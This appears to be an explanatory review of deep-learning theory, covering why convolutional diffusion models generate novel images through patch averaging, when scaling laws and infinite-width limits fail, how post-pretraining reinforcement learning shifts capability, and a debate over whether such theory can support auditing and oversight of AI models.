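To generate an image, one starts from noise and repeatedly moves it toward the estimate while lowering σ. Suppose the squared distances from z to the two nearest training images are 10 and 12. The second image has 89% as much weight as the first at σ = 3, but only about 0.0015% as much at σ = 0.3. Moving toward the nearest image also increases that image's weight, so the process ends at an exact copy of a training image.

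A network that solved its training task perfectly would therefore never generate anything new. Real diffusion models do generate new images, so something must keep them from learning the perfect solution.

### Two constraints

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, looked for the cause in convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. They assumed only two things about the network:

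- *Locality.* Each output pixel depends only on a square patch of the noisy image around it.
- *Equivariance.* The network treats all positions alike, so shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount.

The best denoiser under these constraints follows from the same reasoning as before. The available information is now a noisy patch, with no indication of where it came from. The best estimate for a pixel is therefore an average over all patches p of that size, from every position in every training image:

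estimate = Σ wₚ · (centre pixel of p), where wₚ ∝ exp(−|z_patch − p|²/(2σ²)).

Different pixels can now move toward different training images. Kamb and Ganguli proved that if the process converges, every pixel ends up equal to the centre pixel of the training patch that most resembles its surroundings. They call the result a *patch mosaic*.

Convolutional networks usually surround the image with zeros, which reveal how close a patch is to the edge. The formula therefore compares patches near an edge only with training patches in the same position relative to that edge.

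### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the training set has two images, each a ring of six pixels, one all white (1) and the other all black (−1). If s is the sum of the noisy values in a patch, white is e^(2s/σ²) times as probable as black, and the probability-weighted average of 1 and −1 is tanh(s/σ²). The perfect denoiser's patch is the whole ring, and the local denoiser's patch in this example is a pixel and its two neighbours. The table shows both estimates at σ = 1.

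| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy value | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.3 | −0.8 | −1.1 | −0.4 |
| Perfect denoiser | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Sum over three pixels | 1.7 | 2.4 | 0.7 | −1.6 | −2.3 | −0.6 |
| Local denoiser | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.60 | −0.92 | −0.98 | −0.54 |

As σ falls, the perfect denoiser makes the whole ring white, which is a copy of a training image. The local denoiser produces three white pixels followed by three black ones, an image that is not in the training set. It can generate any image in which each pixel matches at least one of its neighbours. There are 20 such images for a ring of six pixels and about 1.9 million for a ring of 30.

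Equivariance makes no difference here because the training images look the same everywhere. If the only training image were instead a black ring with one white pixel, a local denoiser with information about position would reproduce it exactly, whereas an equivariant one could put the white pixel anywhere or produce several.

Something similar happens with pictures of clothes. Late in generation, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, too small to show how many legs a pair of trousers already has. The formula sometimes produces trousers with three legs, and so do the trained networks, often from the same starting noise.

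### How well the formula matches trained networks

Kamb and Ganguli trained two small convolutional networks, a ResNet and a U-Net, on four datasets. Each output pixel of the ResNet can depend on at most 17 × 17 input pixels. The U-Net shrinks the image in stages and enlarges it again, so each output pixel can depend on the whole image. They ran the formula and each network on the same 100 samples of starting noise and compared the resulting images pixel by pixel. The table gives the median r², which is 1 for a perfect match.

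| Dataset | ResNet: local formula | ResNet: perfect denoiser | U-Net: local formula | U-Net: perfect denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| FashionMNIST (clothes) | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

For the U-Net on faces, a version of the formula without equivariance did better, at 0.90. Eyes and mouths appear in nearly the same place in every CelebA picture, and a U-Net can infer each pixel's position.

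The formula has no trained weights, but Kamb and Ganguli used trained networks to choose its patch sizes. At each noise level, they tried a range of sizes and kept the one that best matched the network's output on separate test runs. The best size shrank during generation, ending at 3 × 3 pixels. They had no way to calculate these sizes in advance, so the formula could not replace training a network. Still, the calibration can't account for the agreement, because it sets only one patch size for each of 20 steps, while a single CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers.

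The figures above are for networks that generated images in 150 steps. With 20 steps, the same number the formula used, the median match for the U-Net on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.90 to 0.82. Kamb and Ganguli have no explanation for this drop.

Many diffusion models also contain attention layers, which let distant parts of an image influence one another directly. For a U-Net with attention that someone else had trained on CIFAR-10, the formula's median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the perfect denoiser. The network's image often looked like a recognizable object cut out of the formula's mosaic, with the background smoothed.

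### Where does the locality come from?

In *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024), Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues developed a similar patch-based denoiser at about the same time, but studied four larger networks, two of them transformers. All four were close to the perfect denoiser at very high and very low noise, and differed from it in similar ways at intermediate levels. A transformer's attention covers the whole image from the first layer, so convolution can't explain an error that all four share.

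Niedoba and colleagues compared whole generated images using a similarity score designed to detect copies. Images from their patch-based method scored 0.55 on average against the networks' images, and images from the perfect denoiser scored 0.34. The patch-based images were similar in content to the networks' images but had visible flaws, because small errors built up from step to step.

In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue that locality comes from the correlations between pixels. For example, suppose two pixels each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The best linear estimate of the first pixel is a weighted sum of both noisy values. When the noise has a variance of 1, the weights are 0.37 for the pixel itself and 0.28 for its neighbour. When the variance is 0.01, they are 0.95 and 0.04. The neighbour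 contributes much less when the noise is weak, so the useful patch shrinks during generation whatever the architecture. The best linear estimate for whole images, called the *Wiener filter*, can be calculated from the covariance of the training images alone.

On CIFAR-10, a U-Net and a diffusion transformer depended on nearly the same surrounding pixels as the Wiener filter. On centred photographs of faces, the pattern of dependence followed correlations in the data, such as those between the two eyes, instead of forming a compact patch as it had on CIFAR-10.

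Lukoianov and colleagues also deliberately changed the correlations by adding a faint letter W, in a random colour, to every CIFAR-10 image. They then trained a new U-Net on these images. At low noise levels, its output at the centre pixel depended on a W-shaped set of pixels, many of them far away. This is strong evidence that a convolutional network with a large enough view learns its patches from the data.

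They then replaced Kamb and Ganguli's calibrated square patches with patches whose shapes were calculated from the covariance, a different one for each pixel. They also dropped equivariance, which had not improved the match. The table gives the r² with the outputs of a U-Net without attention, averaged over 128 images.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect denoiser | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
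| Kamb and Ganguli | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Niedoba and colleagues | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Same network, new starting weights | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Kamb and Ganguli's formula scores far lower here than in their own test, but so does the perfect denoiser, and the two tests used different networks and numbers of steps. Scores are therefore comparable only within each table. The last row shows how much the best formula still fails to predict, especially on digits.

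The Wiener filter does well for such a crude method, and it may partly explain why different networks agree. The Kempner Institute's *The Hidden Linear Structure in Diffusion Models* explains that a linear denoiser has an exact solution, in which each main pattern of the data appears in the final image according to how strongly the starting noise contained it. Networks that have learned the same covariance should therefore produce roughly the same image from the same noise. However, pixel-by-pixel measures probably favour the smooth, blurry images that linear denoisers produce. On Niedoba's similarity score, the linear denoiser did no better than the perfect denoiser.

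Kadkhodaie and colleagues instead describe the network as breaking the noisy image into wave-like patterns that follow its contours, then shrinking the weak ones. They found these patterns by examining a trained network, so the patterns help explain its output but don't predict it. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) found further support for such patterns in convolutional U-Nets but not in diffusion transformers, so the patterns can't be the general explanation either.

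Kamb and Ganguli's averaging over patches still holds given these results, but the reason for it changes. Convolution can impose locality, as it does in the small ResNet, but locality can also arise without it, and the data can determine the size and shape of the patches. Equivariance is useful for some datasets but wrong for others.

### Why architecture still matters

Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, object that neither locality nor the data can fully explain the images a diffusion model generates. They trained variants of a U-Net on the same 1,000 photographs of faces and generated images from the same noise.

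| Change to the U-Net | Result |
|---|---|
| None (three pooling layers, which shrink the image) | New, fairly realistic faces |
| Four pooling layers | Mostly copies of training images |
| Two pooling layers | Badly distorted faces |
| Fewer channels | Blurred faces |
| Edges wrapped around instead of padded with zeros | Facial features in the wrong places |

The last two variants had the same data and the same maximum patch size as the standard network but generated very different images. Levine and Weiss also got new images from fully connected networks, which have no locality, by making the hidden layers narrower than the number of training images. Copying is unusually easy with only 1,000 training images, so architecture may matter less on large datasets. But the experiment rules out a theory based on the covariance alone.

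Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, calculate when a patch-based denoiser starts to copy. It copies if a noisy patch contains enough information to identify a single training image. Picking one image out of N takes ln N units of information. When the noise is strong, each pixel supplies about 1/σ² units, so a patch L pixels wide supplies about L²/σ². Setting the two equal gives a critical width of

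L ≈ σ√(ln N),

up to a constant. Halving the noise halves the critical width, while increasing the training set from 50,000 to 5 million images raises it by only 19%. Larger patches copy, and smaller ones leave out useful information, so the best width is close to the critical one. On three datasets, this width was also close to the distance over which pixel correlations help remove noise. This helps explain why patch sizes calculated from correlations work without causing copying.

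Hunt and colleagues also tested the local formula on U-Nets with attention and on diffusion transformers. They split each dataset into two parts with no images in common and applied the formula and both kinds of network to each part. All six resulting images were very similar. The median r² between formula and network peaked at about 0.85 to 0.93 after 10 to 30 passes through the data, then slowly declined. The theory leaves out the effects of architecture and the training process, so it can't predict how fast a network will move away from the formula.

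## Deciding in advance where a simple model will fail

Simple models of training fail for a few recurring reasons, and you can check for most of them before relying on a prediction. The table lists four questions based on these reasons, each with a quick check and an example of failure from an earlier prediction task. A *circuit* is a group of connected neurons that carries out one step of a network's computation.

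| Question | Quick check | Documented failure |
|---|---|---|
| Is the target one particular behaviour or circuit, as opposed to an average? | Train the network twice from different random weights and see how much the answer changes | The theory of modular addition gives the form of the features, but not which frequency a particular neuron learns |
| Does the answer depend on structure in the data that the model leaves out? | Train on artificial data that have only the statistics the model uses, and compare | By the linear theory, a network can't learn the target x₁x₂, but nonlinear networks do |
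| Does being finite help in a way that no infinite limit shares? | Measure at three or more sizes and see whether the results approach the limit | A perfect denoiser only copies, but fully connected networks with narrow layers generated new images |
| Will the training method change? | Do a small run with the new method | Gradient descent learns strong modes first, but simplified Muon finishes weak ones first |

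The first check also shows how accurate a prediction can be. When Lukoianov and colleagues retrained their CIFAR-10 image generator from new starting weights, its outputs matched the original's with an r² of 0.85. The squared error between two such networks is about twice the squared error between either one and the average of many. A formula that leaves out the starting weights can therefore reach an r² of about 0.92 at best.

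### Averages and single abilities

The test loss of a language model is an average over many kinds of text, so it changes smoothly and is comparatively easy to predict. Users care more about what the model can do, and the average contains little information about any single ability. Suppose one token in 10,000 belongs to a certain kind of puzzle, and training lowers the loss on those tokens from 4 to 0. The average loss falls by only 0.0004. The forecast for Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 was unusually accurate, but its margin of 0.3% on a final loss of about 0.80 was still 0.0024, six times the drop from learning the puzzle.

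An ability can also appear suddenly while the loss falls steadily. If an answer takes 20 correct tokens in a row and the loss on each is 0.2, the model gets the whole answer right with probability e^(−4), or about 2%. Halving the loss raises this to 14%, and halving it again raises it to 37%.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data on how well the losses of small models predict the task performance of larger ones. Performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) lists other patterns. As models grow, performance on some tasks stays flat and then improves abruptly, while on others it gets worse, or gets worse before it gets better. Using a smoother score removes some of this irregularity, but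 not all.

*Small-Scale Experiments* also describes a more reliable result, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues published in 2025. Models trained on the same data have about the same abilities if they have the same loss, even if they differ in size, hyperparameters, architecture or how they split text into tokens. This is compatible with the 39% because an engineer can estimate a model's score from another model that has already reached the same loss, but can't reliably extend the curve to losses that no model has reached.

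*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the losses of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

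The same problem occurs in chemical language models, which learn from molecules written as strings of characters. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) found that their loss fell with more parameters, data or compute, but their performance varied a lot across later tasks. The paper recommends regularly testing candidate models on a small sample of the task one cares about, which takes few resources and gives a measurement instead of an uncertain prediction.

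### Is a theory of data missing?

The link between loss and abilities holds only while the training data stay the same, so anyone who changes the data has to measure it again. The scaling exponents have a similar problem, since they changed with the training sequences in Barkeshli and colleagues' experiments.

A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* argued that the field should look to the data. In the commenter's view, the theory of networks and training is already fairly sophisticated but has been hard to connect to the best language models, which suggests that the important complexity lies in the data. The argument rests on the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which imply that no learning method beats any other on new inputs when averaged over all possible targets. A model that generalizes from its training text to a new task must therefore use something the two have in common.

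Nobody can yet describe what that is. The commenter's example was that writing Ruby is obviously more like writing Python than like designing a jet turbine. But it is not clear how one could work out in advance which two tasks are alike from only a loss function for each of the three.

LawrenceC replied that the same theorems imply that generalization depends on the learner too, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data. Zhang's 2016 experiment with random labels had already shown that a theory of generalization has to refer to the data, so establishing this did not require ten more years of theory. LawrenceC then asked why a theory of data should be more useful than the theory of training, and why anyone should assume that an adequate explanation exists.

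Simon and colleagues think the field needs both theories and count the theory of data as part of their programme. They point out that models often seem to learn from a small set of statistics, and ask what those statistics are and whether they change during training.

The more successful simple models support this position, because many of them already contain a small theory of data. The word2vec theory uses how often two words occur together, Karkada's learning curves use the variances of images along their main directions, and Cagnetta's exponents use how quickly correlations between tokens fade. But each statistic works for one task, and theorists found them case by case. Until they have a general method, the check in the table is the best substitute. Bardone and colleagues applied it to a diffusion model and found that a theory based on averages and pairwise correlations would be adequate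 for only about the first 1,000 steps.

### The Discretization Hypothesis

Much of the theory of large networks relies on what Simon and colleagues call the *Discretization Hypothesis*, which holds that a practical network is a noisy, finite approximation to an infinite one. A weather forecast calculated on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere in much the same way, and a finer grid reduces the error but takes more computation. Similarly, more neurons, more layers or smaller training steps should bring a network closer to its limit and usually improve it.

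If the hypothesis is right, finite size saves time, memory and data, but typically makes a network worse. Simon and colleagues say that a general benefit of finite size that can't be gained in any other way would falsify it.

#### Evidence for it

Hyperparameter transfer is the best practical evidence. Settings tuned on a version of GPT-3 with width 256 worked well at width 4,096, as expected if both networks approximate the same limit. The evidence is not conclusive, because convergence to a limit doesn't guarantee useful transfer and part of μP's success may come from its effect on warmup.

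The learning rate is a more interesting test because a finite learning rate sometimes does help. In the full-batch experiments of Damian and colleagues, networks trained with larger steps generalized better. But the central flow, a smooth equation that penalizes sharpness, reproduces the effect of large steps on the path of training. One could in principle add this penalty to a continuous process, so the benefit doesn't seem to require finite steps.

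#### Evidence against it

Finite networks do better than the lazy limit of infinite width, since lazy training lowered the accuracy of Chizat's image classifiers by about 30 percentage points. Theorists concluded that this was the wrong limit and replaced it with the rich one. They were probably right, but the change also shows how hard the hypothesis is to falsify, because its defenders can look for another limit whenever a finite network beats one.

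Researchers sometimes don't know which limit to use. In a deep network with skip connections, if each block's contribution is scaled by 1/L, where L is the depth, the signal changes smoothly from layer to layer in the infinite-depth limit, whereas scaling by 1/√L makes it wander randomly. Simon and colleagues report that transformers converge to qualitatively different solutions in the two cases, and that it is not yet clear which limit is more important.

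The order in which the width N and the depth L go to infinity can matter too. According to Caesar's formula, the typical squared signal in an untrained ReLU network without skip connections shrinks by a factor of e^(−2.5L/N).

- If the width goes to infinity first, the factor is 1 at any depth.
- If the depth goes to infinity first, the factor is 0 at any width.
- If both grow with L/N fixed at 1.5, the factor stays at 2.4%, as in Caesar's network with 96 layers of width 64.

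Only the last of these limits describes that network. Theorists face a similar choice with data. An infinitely large network can fit any fixed dataset perfectly, so they have to let the data and the network grow together to describe how loss falls with model size.

The image generators of Levine and Weiss come closest to a counterexample, since their small width prevented copying. They still don't falsify the hypothesis, because convolutional networks avoid copying by other means.

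The evidence so far favours the hypothesis as a guide to width and learning rate in large networks. The hypothesis is too vague to settle in general, because nobody has specified which limit a given network is supposed to approximate. Anyone using an infinite-width formula should therefore test it at several widths. Even a steady trend may not continue. In one of Ghosh's experiments, for example, the best learning rate shifted abruptly.

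### When the training method changes

The models of learning-rate schedules and scaling exponents describe *pretraining*, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. Companies then train the model further with *reinforcement learning*, which rewards it for good outputs, such as a correct solution to a coding problem. During reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data, which change as it learns, and the derivations for pretraining don't account for this. Simon and colleagues list reinforcement learning among the methods to which theorists might one day apply solvable models.

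In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to Pachocki, Kaplan (2026) agreed that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but pointed out that the loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, compared OpenAI's published losses with the same models' scores on Anthropic's own index of general capability. The table gives these figures, as listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

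| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

OpenAI used much more reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. Of the other two models, the one with the lower loss has the higher score, as expected. But o1 scores 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o, although their losses are the same. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) also have nearly equal losses, and they score 130, 133 and 140.

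Mowshowitz notes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all the progress came from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. A forecast based on loss alone would have missed that progress.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026) measured the effect in 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov predicted each model's score on another capability index from two numbers, the model's release date and the loss of the pretrained model it was built on. This simple formula explained 90% of the variance in scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, 52% of the 13.3 points a year that the best such models gained overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The results changed little whether Ivanov measured the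 loss on code, web pages or other text.

The formula is useful, but the release date is only a proxy for what developers had learned about later training. It can't be used to predict whether that progress will speed up or stop. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to models whose weights are secret.

Pretraining can change as well. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's losses over time. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, about seven times as fast. A fitted trend like this can't predict when it will break, because it doesn't include the methods that produce it.

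### Do trained networks end up alike?

A simple model built for one network is more likely to work for another if the two learn similar things. Simon and colleagues cite many studies in which networks developed similar *representations* (the internal signals that inputs produce) despite having different starting weights, architectures or even kinds of data. The similarity seemed to grow as models got larger and better, including between models of text and models of images. The *Platonic Representation Hypothesis* is the idea that models are converging on one shared representation.

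Since the neurons in such networks don't correspond, researchers compare the relations between inputs rather than individual neurons. A global measure tests whether the similarities among all the inputs match in two networks, and a local one tests whether each input has the same nearest neighbours in both.

Both kinds of score can be high by chance. If two very wide layers contained only random numbers, every pair of inputs would be about equally far apart in both layers, so a measure based on distances could give the layers a nearly perfect similarity score. Comparing every layer of one network with every layer of another and keeping the best match also gives deeper networks more chances at a high score.

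*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects for this by comparing each score with the scores that chance would produce. After the correction, little evidence of global convergence remained, but the networks still agreed about nearest neighbours. Most of the convergence that earlier studies had reported came from the networks' width and depth. The paper calls the weaker claim of local agreement the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and leaves open why networks agree locally but not globally.

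*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) varied how closely the similarities in two networks must match to count as agreeing. Both local and global alignment weakened as the criterion became stricter. In one version of the test, 196 of 204 pairs of models had statistically significant global alignment at a tolerance of 0.001, but only 123 did at 0.0001. Different networks therefore seem to share a rough arrangement of inputs, but not exact distances. A theory of which inputs are neighbours in a network is more likely to carry over to other networks than a theory of the distances between them.

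### The dispute over scope and usefulness

Even a simple model that passes all four checks may not answer the question someone cares about. In *Quick Paper Review*, LawrenceC argues that learning mechanics can't identify the algorithm a particular network has learned, and so can't serve as a rigorous auditing tool. LawrenceC concludes that learning mechanics would fall short of a scientific theory of deep learning even if it achieved everything its supporters hope for.

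The objection about auditing is strong because auditors often look for rare behaviour, while these theories predict averages. Suppose a model does something dangerous on one prompt in a million. A test on 100,000 random prompts would miss it about 90% of the time, and the behaviour would have almost no effect on the average loss.

Simon and colleagues do not claim their programme could do this job alone. They compare learning mechanics to physics, and *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to find the features and circuits inside a trained network, to biology. The study of a model's abilities, personality and goals is like psychology. They doubt that mathematics alone can reach these higher levels, because functions that involve meaning are hard to write down. For example, nobody can write a formula that tells dogs from cats by their pixel values, which is why people train networks to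 do it.

They do think that the physics can support the biology. Interpretability researchers rely on several assumptions that a theory of training might derive, limit or refute:

- *Linear representability:* each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of internal signals.
- *Locality:* one can find a feature or circuit in a particular part of the network.
- *Sparsity:* each feature matters for only a small fraction of inputs.
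- *Compositionality:* complicated computations are built out of simpler ones.

The theory of word2vec is an early example for the first of these, but theorists have nothing comparable for large language models.

The critics also say that the theory has helped little with those models. Simon and colleagues reply that "local theories" of single components can be useful long before anyone explains a whole model, and that rules for scaling hyperparameters already are. They add that major sciences usually took several decades to develop, and that many of the phenomena they want to explain only appeared with the large models of the last few years. LawrenceC accepts the point about time, but not the claim that the theory is already useful in general. On present evidence, LawrenceC is closer to right about language models, where the most widely used results are either μP or fitted curves.

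Another objection is that AI systems will work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues think breakthroughs are more likely to come from experts working with AI, at least for a while. They also argue that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand themselves, unless they trust those systems to police one another. LawrenceC found this the weakest of their replies, largely because it assumes that present theory is useful. The mathematical results OpenAI has reported make it harder to be confident that human experts will stay essential, but they don't affect the argument about oversight.

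Simon and colleagues hope theory will aid safety by identifying the quantities regulators need to describe large models clearly. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues have a more specific aim that addresses the problem with averages. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026), they want to adapt *renormalization*, a set of methods from physics for replacing fine detail with a coarser description while keeping track of how much the detail matters. An auditor could then examine a simplified description of a network and know the largest effect the omitted parts could have.

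Greenspan and colleagues take their example from *sparse autoencoders*, tools that split a network's internal signals into many features, only a few of which are active at once. These tools grew out of a hypothesis about how networks store features, which researchers tested in a toy model and then scaled up. The features found depend on how many are allowed. With a small number, there may be a single feature for scientists, which a larger number may split into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Greenspan and colleagues want a theory to determine which level of detail matches what the network has learned. Their paper is a research agenda, and they acknowledge that the result may be diagnostics rather than guarantees for when fine detail can safely be ignored.
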